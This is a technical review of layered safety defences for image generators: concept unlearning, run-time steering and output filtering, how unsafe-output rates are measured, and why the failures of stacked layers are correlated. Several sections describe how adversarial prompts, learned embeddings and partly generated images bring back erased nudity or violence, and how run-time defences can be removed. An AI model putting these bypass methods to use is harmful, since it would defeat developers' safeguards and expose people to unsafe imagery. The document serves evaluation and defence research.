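# Layered defences in image generation: what unsafe content still gets through unlearning, concept editing and output filtering

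## The three layers and how unsafe output is counted

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model that anyone can download, was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web. Its developers left in the images that the dataset's makers had marked as possibly inappropriate. A model trained this way can produce pornography, gore and hate imagery, sometimes when users haven't asked for it.

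Developers try to stop unsafe pictures by changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) before anyone uses it, steering a generation while it runs, or checking the finished picture before the user sees it. What each defence misses depends a good deal on which part of the system it acts on.

### From prompt to picture

Most research on these defences concerns diffusion models. In training, the developers add random noise to an image in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a little, and repeats, typically about 50 times. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey, explains that Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, because full-size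 images would take far more computing. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

The words come in through a text encoder, usually a network called CLIP, which converts the prompt into a list of vectors known as embeddings. The denoising network reads them through cross-attention layers:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

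Here $Q$ comes from the image so far, $c$ is the embedded prompt, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The model scores how well each region of the image matches each word, then gives that region a blend of the words' values, weighted by those scores. $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore determine what a word contributes to the image, which makes them attractive matrices to edit.

A model that merely reads the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, set out before building on it. During training the developers drop the text at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

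$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c_p)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s_g\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c_p$ is the encoded prompt, and $s_g$ is the guidance scale, usually between 0 and 20. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. A scale of 1 gives the prompted prediction unchanged, and a higher scale exaggerates the prompt's effect. If the network predicts 0.20 for some element without the prompt and 0.25 with it, a scale of 8 yields 0.20 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.60.

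Some current systems work differently. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator inside its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, as a language model does. Several recent open models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise to picture. A filter on finished images can be used with any of these systems, but a method that adjusts noise predictions would need redesigning for an autoregressive model.

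### Where the defences sit

Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, describe a recipe that many of these methods share. The developer picks a target concept $c^*$ to remove and an anchor concept $c$ to put in its place, then trains a copy of the model to minimise

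$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Phi(x_t,c,t)-\hat{\Phi}(x_t,c^*,t)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the original network, $\hat{\Phi}$ the copy and $x_t$ the noisy image. The copy learns to answer a request for the target as the original would have answered a request for the anchor. Erased Stable Diffusion, an early and much-used example, takes a neutral concept as its anchor, so a request for nudity should come out as something bland.

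Other unlearning methods skip the training and calculate new cross-attention weights directly. The best known is Unified Concept Editing (Gandikota et al., 2024). Despite its name, it counts as unlearning here because it changes the model's weights.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Xie and colleagues use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of particular training examples, and describe "concept erasure" as something that happens while the model runs. Yet their first illustration of concept erasure shows Erased Stable Diffusion, which retrains weights, and they call the result "the unlearned model" in the caption. Novello and colleagues class run-time steering as "post-processing", along with image filters. Readers therefore have to check in each paper whether the weights changed.

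Concept editing, as the term applies here, leaves the weights alone and steers a single generation. Safe Latent Diffusion is the standard example. At each step it makes one more noise prediction, conditioned on a text $S$ that lists unwanted content, and subtracts a correction inside the guidance formula:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s_g\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

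The method moves the image away from the listed unsafe concepts with the same arithmetic that moves it towards the prompt. The weight $\mu$ varies by element and is zero wherever the prompted prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a set threshold. This is meant to confine the correction to parts of the image that are becoming unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues also recommend leaving the first few steps uncorrected in most settings, so that the composition can settle. Other methods act earlier, on the text embeddings. SAFREE, for instance, finds words in the prompt that lie close to a set of unsafe concepts and removes the component of their embeddings that points towards those concepts.

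Output filtering checks the finished image. Stable Diffusion ships with a filter that embeds each picture and withholds it if the embedding is too close to any of 17 nudity-related concepts. The filter doesn't check for gore, so a bloody picture passes unless it is also sexual. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, also uses a detector to judge the picture, but does so before the picture is finished. About halfway through denoising, a classifier examines an estimate of the final latent and can stop the run.

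Who can switch off a defence also depends on its layer. Novello and colleagues say the main drawback of steering and filtering is that anyone who runs the model can remove them. Schramowski and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when Lexica, a public site built around Stable Diffusion, produced images that the model's own filter would have withheld. Unlearning is built into the model's weights, so it can't be removed in the same way, though anyone who has the weights can still retrain them. Users of a hosted service can't access the weights, the steering or the filter.

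Companies also filter training data and screen prompts. Training-data filtering removes unsafe pictures before the model learns from them. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual content out of the image data but kept a text encoder trained without that filtering, and Schramowski and colleagues found that associations between some ethnic terms and nudity were weaker but still present. Prompt screening checks the request before generation starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a system in which a language model first refuses requests that break policy. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and later checks the output before the user sees it. Checking the uploaded picture matters because many requests now ask for an edit to a photograph, and whether an edit is harmful can depend on the photograph as well as the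 wording.

### What counts as unsafe

Schramowski and colleagues use seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Their definition covers material that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety, and they concede that it is highly subjective. OpenAI also tests for extremism, political content, abuse, and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. It treats these depictions as more pressing now that its images look more like photographs.

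Dangerous instructions are a newer category of unsafe output, because image models can now write legible text. OpenAI tested its image models' knowledge with the questions it uses for language models. The models wrote their reasoning and a final answer inside an image, and OpenAI graded the answer. Neither of the two models in Images 2.5 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk, but as a precaution OpenAI applies its biological-risk policy to every input and output.

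Two studies can use the same category name for different things. Schramowski and colleagues counted a nude as inappropriate only if it showed exposed genitals. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of safety across several kinds of harm, instructs its automated judge to count lingerie and "sexualized body focus" as sexual too. Its question about illegal activity covers arrest and imprisonment, and its question about violence covers police force, so an ordinary news photograph of an arrest could fail both. Wang and colleagues test for pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, including SpongeBob, that a company might not want to reproduce, so a high safety score on their test isn't evidence of safety on hate or self-harm.

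### Prompt sets and detectors

Researchers test a defence by sending it prompts and judging the images that come back. The most common prompt set is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues collected them by searching Lexica with 26 keywords and keeping the prompts behind the matching images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from these prompts 39% of the time, ranging from 34% to 52% across the seven categories. Only 1.5% of the prompts register as toxic on a standard text scorer, so a blocklist of bad words would have caught very few of them.

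Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of adversarial prompts, which software optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion to produce content that a model or its defences should block. Wang and colleagues ran both sets, along with I2P and their own RevGen set, on newer models without defences. For each set's pornographic prompts, the table gives the share of images that an AI judge flagged.

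| Prompt set | Origin of the prompts | Z-Image-Turbo | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | optimised against older models | 50.0% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | optimised against older models | 11.2% | 25.5% | 1.2% |
| I2P | real users | 16.5% | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| RevGen | descriptions of real images | 64.1% | 76.9% | 30.5% |

FLUX.2-klein rarely produces unsafe images on the MMA-Diffusion adversarial prompts, but it produces them more than half the time on another adversarial set. The low rate may only mean that the MMA-Diffusion prompts have become outdated, since an attack tuned to one model may not transfer to its successors. A model's unsafe rate therefore means little unless the paper names the prompts used to measure it.

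Studies usually count unsafe images with a detector, a classifier that labels each image safe or unsafe. NudeNet detects nudity and exposed body parts. Q16, adapted with datasets of moral judgements, flags many other kinds of inappropriate content, but also some innocent images. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either detector flagged it. Newer studies often use a general vision-language model instead. Products use the same kinds of detector as filters, so a study's results will not count unsafe images that both the filter and the study's own detector miss.

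### Rates, and what they are rates of

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests to an image generator, 200 harmful and 800 harmless. With no defence, 120 of the harmful requests produce an unsafe image. The other 80 produce safe images, perhaps because the model misinterpreted the requests. The tester then adds an output filter, which blocks 108 of the 120 unsafe images and lets 12 through. It also blocks 24 images from the harmless requests.

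- Recall is the share of unsafe images that the filter catches: 108 of 120, or 90%.
- The defence success rate is the share of harmful requests that end without an unsafe image reaching the user: 188 of 200, or 94%. Its complement, 6%, is the residual risk.
- Over-blocking is the share of harmless requests that the defence refuses or distorts: 24 of 800, or 3%.

The success rate is higher than the recall only because it also counts the 80 requests that would have failed without the filter. With a weaker set of prompts, in which only 40 of the 200 harmful requests worked without the filter, the same 90% recall would give a success rate of 98%. The "safety rate" that Wang and colleagues report is even more generous, since it counts every request in the test, including harmless ones. Z-Image-Turbo scored 51% on it with no guardrail. OpenAI sorts its test prompts into those that yield a safe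 image, those where the system blocks the result, and those where an unsafe image would reach the user. The last group corresponds to residual risk.

Over-blocking gets less attention, partly because most prompt sets contain only risky requests and so can't be used to measure it. Wang and colleagues include harmless prompts that are deliberately close to a forbidden category, such as a description of a character who resembles a protected one. Their measure, "benign disturbance", counts pictures whose meaning the defence has changed as well as pictures it has blocked. Including changed pictures matters for concept editing, which rarely blocks a request but can produce a different picture from the one the user asked for.

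Averages per image can also understate how much unsafe content a user sees. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each prompt, and 39% of all the images were inappropriate. But they estimated that a user who tried 25 of the prompts should expect at least one batch in which 96% of the images were inappropriate.

None of these figures translates directly into ordinary use, where harmful requests are an unknown and probably small share of traffic. If the filter from the example received a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, then at the same rates 60 unsafe images would reach users. That is 0.006% of all requests, compared with 1.2% in the test, because a smaller share of the requests is harmful. The filter would correctly block 540 images and wrongly block 29,970.

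The same caution applies to published numbers. In OpenAI's September test, 1.09% of prompts to one of the two models led to an unsafe image that the system would have shown. OpenAI warns that it designed the prompts to break its policies and that they do not represent production traffic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put usage at 4 billion images a week. Applying the 1.09% rate to that total gives nearly 44 million unsafe images a week, but this estimate would be right only if all requests resembled the test prompts. If one request in 1,000 did, the estimate would be about 44,000 a week; if one in 100,000 did, it would be about 440. The system card does not report what share of real requests resemble the test prompts.

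Real use can also be worse than the test, because a determined person can rephrase a refused prompt and try again, while a fixed set of prompts does not adapt. Adversarial tests also leave out innocent requests that produce unsafe images. When Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion neutral prompts about people's bodies in 50 countries, 35% of the images on average contained explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%.

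## What stacking defences can achieve in theory

Suppose an image service has three layers of defence, each of which misses 11.5% of harmful requests, and an unsafe image reaches the user only when all three miss. If the layers miss independently of one another, the probability of this is 0.115 × 0.115 × 0.115, or about 0.0015, so one or two of every 1,000 harmful requests would succeed.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme case, in which ten safety techniques each fail a tenth of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all failed in exactly the same cases, the ten together would still fail a tenth of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

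Two layers miss independently if knowing that the first has missed a request tells you nothing about whether the second will. The second layer's conditional miss rate, which counts only the unsafe cases that the first let through, then equals its miss rate over all cases. Where misses are correlated, the product needs a correction. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of defences for language models, give the joint miss rate of two layers as

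$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. Multiplication is the case $\rho=0$. For two layers that each miss 11.5%, a correlation of 0.37 raises the joint rate from 1.3% to 5.1%.

### When some requests are harder than others

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with critical systems such as flight control. They considered having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

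Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work isn't enough. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

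Multiplication gives the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this work, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the intuition: when one version fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

The error from assuming independence depends on how much difficulty varies, so the assumption isn't safe just because the average failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions cuts that rate roughly a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the cut would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they chose a distribution they thought reasonable.

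Experiments have since supported the basic claim. In a 1986 test described by Littlewood and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million cases and found far more simultaneous failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Groups of three versions that voted were still, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the test with programs written by AI and reports 429 cases in which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 predicted.

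The same mathematics applies to image defences, with requests in place of inputs and layers in place of program versions. One layer that works is enough to stop an unsafe image, so no vote is needed.

This example uses an invented set of 1,000 harmful requests, all of which would produce unsafe images without a defence. Each layer misses 5% of the 900 easy requests and 70% of the 100 hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5%, as in the opening calculation. The example also assumes that the layers miss independently within each group, which favours the defence. The table shows how many unsafe images get through.

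| Layers applied | Easy requests | Hard requests | Total | Miss rate of the latest layer | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| One | 45 | 70 | 115 | 11.5% | 115 |
| Two | 2.3 | 49 | 51.3 | 44.6% | 13.2 |
| Three | 0.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 67.1% | 1.5 |

The formula gives the same result for two layers. The squared mean is 0.0132 and the variance is 0.0380, which add up to 0.0513, or 51.3 requests in 1,000. With three layers, about 34 requests in 1,000 succeed, compared with 1.5 if the rates are simply multiplied.

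The third layer is no weaker than the first, but it receives a harder mix of requests because the first two have already stopped nearly all the easy ones. Hard requests make up 10% of the original set but 96% of what reaches the third layer. A fourth identical layer would miss almost 70% of what reached it and leave 24 unsafe images.

The third layer is still worth having. It stops about 17 unsafe images, more than the 12 it would stop if misses were independent, because more get past the first two layers. It catches 88.5% of harmful requests when tested alone, but that rate can't be assumed to hold behind two other layers.

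The example also shows that improving the layers' performance on hard requests would help most. If the developers eliminated every miss on easy requests, each layer's overall miss rate would fall to 7%, but 34.3 of the 1,000 requests would still succeed. If they instead cut the miss rate on hard requests from 70% to 50%, each layer's overall miss rate would fall only to 9.5%, yet fewer than 13 requests would succeed. The overall success rate also depends heavily on who sends the requests, since someone who has learned to send only hard ones would succeed 34% of the time.

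### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all versions as products of the same process, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that developers build by different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties for two methods, the joint failure rate is

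$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, and then the pair does better than independence predicts.

The first layer from the example could be paired with one that has the same overall miss rate but the opposite weakness, missing 12.5% of the easy requests and only 2.5% of the hard ones. Together they would let through 7.4 requests in 1,000, compared with 51.3 for two identical layers and 13.2 if the two layers' misses were independent. Even a second layer with a much higher overall miss rate can work better than a copy of the first. With one that misses 20% of requests in both groups, the pair would let through 23 in 1,000, fewer than half as many as with the copy.

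Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the formula to systems that detect network intrusions. They conclude that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair, and that each layer should be especially strong against what the others are most likely to miss. They also recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. If at least one layer has a constant miss rate within a type, the tester can safely multiply the layers' miss rates within that type, then add up the results across types. In the invented example, a tester who knew which requests were hard would correctly calculate 34.4 survivors.

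Image defences may have different weaknesses. An oddly worded prompt may get past unlearning and produce an obviously pornographic picture, which an output filter should catch easily. But layers can also miss the same content. Stable Diffusion's own filter doesn't check for gore, so if unlearning had removed only nudity, a request for a gory image would get past both. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming that failures are negatively correlated in a real application. Even assuming independence needs evidence, so the overlap between what real image defences miss has to be measured.

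### Repeated attempts

A miss rate describes one request, but users can try again. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50}\approx 39.5\%$$

Real tries are rarely independent. The 1% may be an average over very different requests. Suppose a tenth of requests have a 10% chance on each try and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but only about 10% of users would succeed within 50 tries, because nearly everyone with a vulnerable request would succeed and nobody else could. If instead 1% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, retrying would not help.

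In the three-layer example, a hard request has a 34.3% chance of getting through on one try. If tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 88%. For an easy request, that chance is only 0.6% even after 50 tries. The variation in difficulty that weakens a stack of defences therefore also means that repeated tries mainly help the minority of requests that are hard to block.

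Whether a new attempt is independent of the previous one depends on what changes between them. Sending the same prompt again starts from different random noise and can produce a different picture, but a prompt screen with a fixed rule will give the same result. A small change of wording may matter a great deal or not at all. Littlewood and colleagues cite a software experiment in which researchers slightly changed inputs that had caused a failure and ran the program again. Depending on the fault, it failed again between 0% and 99% of the time.

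People also learn from refusals, so their later attempts can be more likely to succeed than their first. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once attackers find a weakness, they may use it intensively until someone fixes it. A rate that testers measured before the discovery is then a poor guide to the number of unsafe images that follow.

### Over-blocking adds up

A harmless request has to pass every layer. If each of three layers wrongly blocks or distorts 3% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the combined rate is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. On a million harmless requests, that is about 87,000 mistakes, compared with 30,000 for a single layer.

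If three layers each wrongly block 3% of harmless requests, the stack blocks 3% in total when they all block the same requests, and 9% when they never block the same one. An ideal stack would therefore have layers that miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

Developers can keep total over-blocking across three layers at 3% by holding each layer to about 1%, but that usually means setting a detector to block less readily, so it also misses more unsafe images. A fair comparison of one layer with three should hold total over-blocking constant. Otherwise the stack may look safer partly because it blocks more images of every kind.

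Testing each defence separately can badly underestimate how often the full stack refuses harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a combined false-refusal rate of 60% from separate measurements of seven language-model defences, but the rate was 83% when they ran the whole stack.

### Layers that change what later layers see

Adding a layer that only blocks can't increase the number of unsafe images. On a fixed set of requests, an output filter can remove unsafe pictures but can't add any. Unlearning and concept editing, however, change the picture, so a later layer receives a different input than it otherwise would. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that their formula for joint misses describes two layers examining the same input, which is often not what happens when defences run in sequence.

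In Safe Latent Diffusion, one layer could disable another. The method steers generation with a correction that depends on how far the model's noise prediction for the listed unsafe concepts differs from its prediction with no prompt. If developers have already made the model unlearn nudity, so that it treats the word "nudity" as a neutral prompt, the two predictions become nearly equal and the correction shrinks towards zero. The correction will then do little to stop an adversarial prompt that reaches the model's remaining knowledge of nudity through other wording. With invented numbers, if steering alone lets through 8 of 100 unsafe requests and unlearning alone lets through 20, the combination could let through about 20. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that combining the two approaches often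 brings only marginal gains or even weakens the defence.

Unlearning could weaken an output filter in a similar way. Suppose the original model produces 80 unsafe images from 100 requests and the filter misses 5% of them, so 4 get through. Unlearning halves the number of unsafe images to 40 but distorts them, so the filter now misses 15% and 6 get through. The combination lets through more unsafe images than the filter alone, even though the model produces fewer.

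### What an experiment has to report

Separate miss rates are not enough to predict how well a combination works. Two layers that each miss 115 of 1,000 requests might share none of their misses or all of them, so the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 11.5%. An experiment needs to test each layer alone and in every combination, which for three layers means seven configurations, plus the undefended model as a baseline. All eight should receive the same harmful and harmless prompts, with several images per prompt because outputs vary by chance.

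The experimenters should also report which cases each layer misses, preferably by type of harm. For software checks, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a convenient summary called the coincident-failure ratio, which is the number of cases both layers miss divided by the number expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means they are correlated. The two identical layers in the invented example have a ratio of 3.9. Comparing the combination's result with the overlap then helps to distinguish layers that miss the same cases from layers that interfere with each other.

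Adversarial testers have to send the same prompts to both the unlearned model and the filter to find out whether any single prompt gets past both. If they optimise one set of prompts against unlearning and another against the filter, they learn only whether the same kinds of content can get past each defence. Neither test shows what an attacker could achieve by optimising against the whole stack, so Alotaibi and Ahmed measure that separately. They also attack the undefended model twice, because some topics are easier to elicit than others, which can make results agree even when no defence is involved.

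Confirming that a failure rate is low requires a large test. If none of 200 representative harmful prompts gets through, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need about 4,600 trials without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

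## Unlearning alone: what remains in the changed model

Four methods from 2023 and 2024 represent the main ways of making a model unlearn a concept. Researchers have since improved on them, but newer papers still use them as baselines. How each method works explains much of what remains in the model after unlearning.

### Four ways to change the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, retrains the model so that a forbidden word has roughly the opposite of its usual effect. The developer freezes a copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, and trains the edited model, $\theta$. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, write the objective in a form that also fits recent flow-matching models:

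$$\big\|v_\theta(z,c,t)-\big[v_{\theta^*}(z,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big(v_{\theta^*}(z,c,t)-v_{\theta^*}(z,\varnothing,t)\big)\big]\big\|_2^2$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction, $c$ is the concept to erase, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference in the inner brackets, and ESD reverses the sign of that difference. If the original model predicts 0.20 for some element with no prompt and 0.25 for "nudity", then $\eta=1$ gives the edited model a target of 0.15. With $\eta=0$ the target would be 0.20, and the word would have no effect. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u retrains the denoising network more broadly.

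Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights without any training. Let $W$ be a cross-attention matrix, $e$ the embedding of a phrase to erase, $a$ its harmless anchor and $p$ a phrase whose meaning should stay the same. Methods of this kind look for a new matrix $W'$ that minimises the following sum, as Pham, Truong and colleagues explain in *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026):

$$\sum_e\|W'e-Wa\|_2^2+\sum_p\|W'p-Wp\|_2^2$$

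Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, provided that the last matrix can be inverted:

$$W'=W\Big(\sum_e a e^{T}+\sum_p pp^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_e ee^{T}+\sum_p pp^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

This calculation uses no images. It changes what certain phrases contribute to a picture and leaves the rest of the network, which generates the image, unchanged.

AdvUnlearn, from 2024, builds an attack into the training. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe methods of this type as alternating between two stages. The computer first searches for an embedding $c_{\text{adv}}$ that still draws the concept out of the partly edited model $\Phi_\theta$, by minimising

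$$\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\big\|n-\Phi_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{adv}})\big\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy version of an image that shows the concept and $n$ is the noise in it. A low value means that the model denoises this image well when it receives $c_{\text{adv}}$ as the description, so $c_{\text{adv}}$ still works as a name for the concept. The developer then trains the model to erase that name too, and the search starts again. Averaging over many random samples makes the search more accurate but also slower, so AdvUnlearn draws only one new sample per step.

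*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) introduces DUO, which trains a model to forget unsafe content using images instead of words. DUO pairs each unsafe image with a safe version of the same scene, made by partly re-noising the unsafe image and denoising it with guidance away from the unwanted concept. This keeps the background and composition. Replacing the unsafe word in the prompt often changed the rest of the scene too, so the pair no longer isolated what the model should forget.

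For each image, let $\Delta$ be the edited model's squared error in predicting the noise minus the original model's. With $\Delta^+$ for the safe image and $\Delta^-$ for the unsafe one, the preference loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one. Features that both images share, such as a forest or a face, pull in both directions and roughly cancel. Another term keeps the model's output on pure noise close to the original's, because the preference loss alone damaged unrelated pictures. Park and colleagues left the cross-attention layers untrained to make the result depend less on wording. They intend DUO for use alongside other layers.

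### How the older methods fare in newer tests

Yin and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 142 nudity prompts and 101 violence prompts from I2P, with one image per prompt. They then attacked each edited model with three kinds of adversarial prompt. The table shows how often a detector flagged the images, with a range where results differed across the three attacks. S-GRACE is their own method, so the comparison isn't neutral.

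| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, adversarial | Violence, ordinary prompts | Violence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 43% | 99–100% |
| ESD | 14% | 26–80% | 27% | 79–88% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 17–21% | – | – |
| S-GRACE | 2% | 6–15% | 7% | 7–39% |

ESD does fairly well on ordinary nudity prompts but poorly under attack. The 26% figure comes from Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts target the text encoder rather than any particular edited model. The 80% figure comes from UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises its prompts against the edited model itself. AdvUnlearn, which trains against attacks, resists them much better, as expected. ESD also had little effect on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, where it reduced the nudity rate on ordinary prompts only from 11.3% to 10.3%.

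A low attack success rate can also mean that the model no longer works. When Yin and colleagues removed either of two terms that stabilise S-GRACE, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but the model couldn't produce coherent pictures of anything. Any claim of robustness therefore needs to be reported with a measure of ordinary image quality.

### Removed, or only disconnected from certain words?

If the right prompt can bring back an erased concept, the training can't have removed it completely. It may only have cut the link between the concept and the words developers used in training. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call removing the concept itself "destruction-based removal" and cutting the link "guidance-based avoidance".

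To tell them apart, they erased ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tested for each concept in several ways. In one test, they searched for an input embedding that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the share of correct images for unrelated concepts.

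| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All five methods look about equally good on ordinary prompts, but they differ on the other tests. UCE and ESD-x seem only to disconnect the word "church" from the model's ability to draw one. The model can still draw a church most of the time if it is prompted with something other than the word. This fits how UCE works, since it does not change the parts of the network that produce the image.

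Using a learned embedding or a half-finished picture to bring back the concept hardly worked after gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at denoising pictures of that concept. This suggests that these inputs don't supply the concept from outside, because then they should work on every model, whether or not it retains the concept. But the model trained with gradient ascent also drew many unrelated things badly, so some of its resistance may come from general damage rather than removal of the concept.

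As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of gradient ascent, the model converged on one substitute for the erased concept, usually something similar. Models edited with ESD produced varied pictures instead, much as a model does when given a meaningless prompt. This suggests that ESD makes the concept's name uninformative to the model, while gradient ascent makes the concept itself hard to draw.

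The division isn't clean, because a model treated with STEREO, which combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning, resisted learned embeddings but still completed 21% of the pictures that the original model had begun. Another method that resisted learned embeddings still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing, so services that let users upload pictures for editing may be at risk. Lu and colleagues didn't test nudity or violence, so their percentages don't carry over to unsafe content. However, the large gap between ESD's results on ordinary and adversarial nudity prompts suggests that the same thing happens with unsafe content.

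Pham and colleagues attribute the problem to defining a concept by a keyword. People can ask for Barack Obama as "the first Black U.S. president", or for a banana as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. Erasing the keyword covers only one of many possible descriptions. It can also make the model worse at related concepts, such as "woman" when "man" is erased, because the two share most of their visual features.

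Pham and colleagues' remedy, Diversified Unlearning, trains on many prompts that place the concept in different situations, such as a named actor waving or wearing a red suit. It pairs each prompt with one that replaces the name with an anchor such as "a man". With UCE-type edits, this made models forget the situations too, so for those methods they blend the embeddings of the target and the contexts instead. They report stronger erasure, less collateral damage and better resistance to three recovery attacks, including about a 50% improvement in one score for erasing celebrities. However, the added prompts all contain the keyword, so protection against requests that omit it depends on how far the model generalises.

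Like keywords, fixed lists of test prompts cover only the phrasings that someone thought of. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore used a group of language-model agents to propose tests, run them and revise them based on the results. The agents found 4.3% more failures than the strongest of five other automated testers. Their advantage was greater on concepts that researchers consider easy to remove, which suggests that removal seems to succeed on these concepts partly because the tests are easy. A test counts as successful if any of several outputs shows the concept, so the result measures whether an edited model can fail, not how often it does.

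### Faster models are harder to clean

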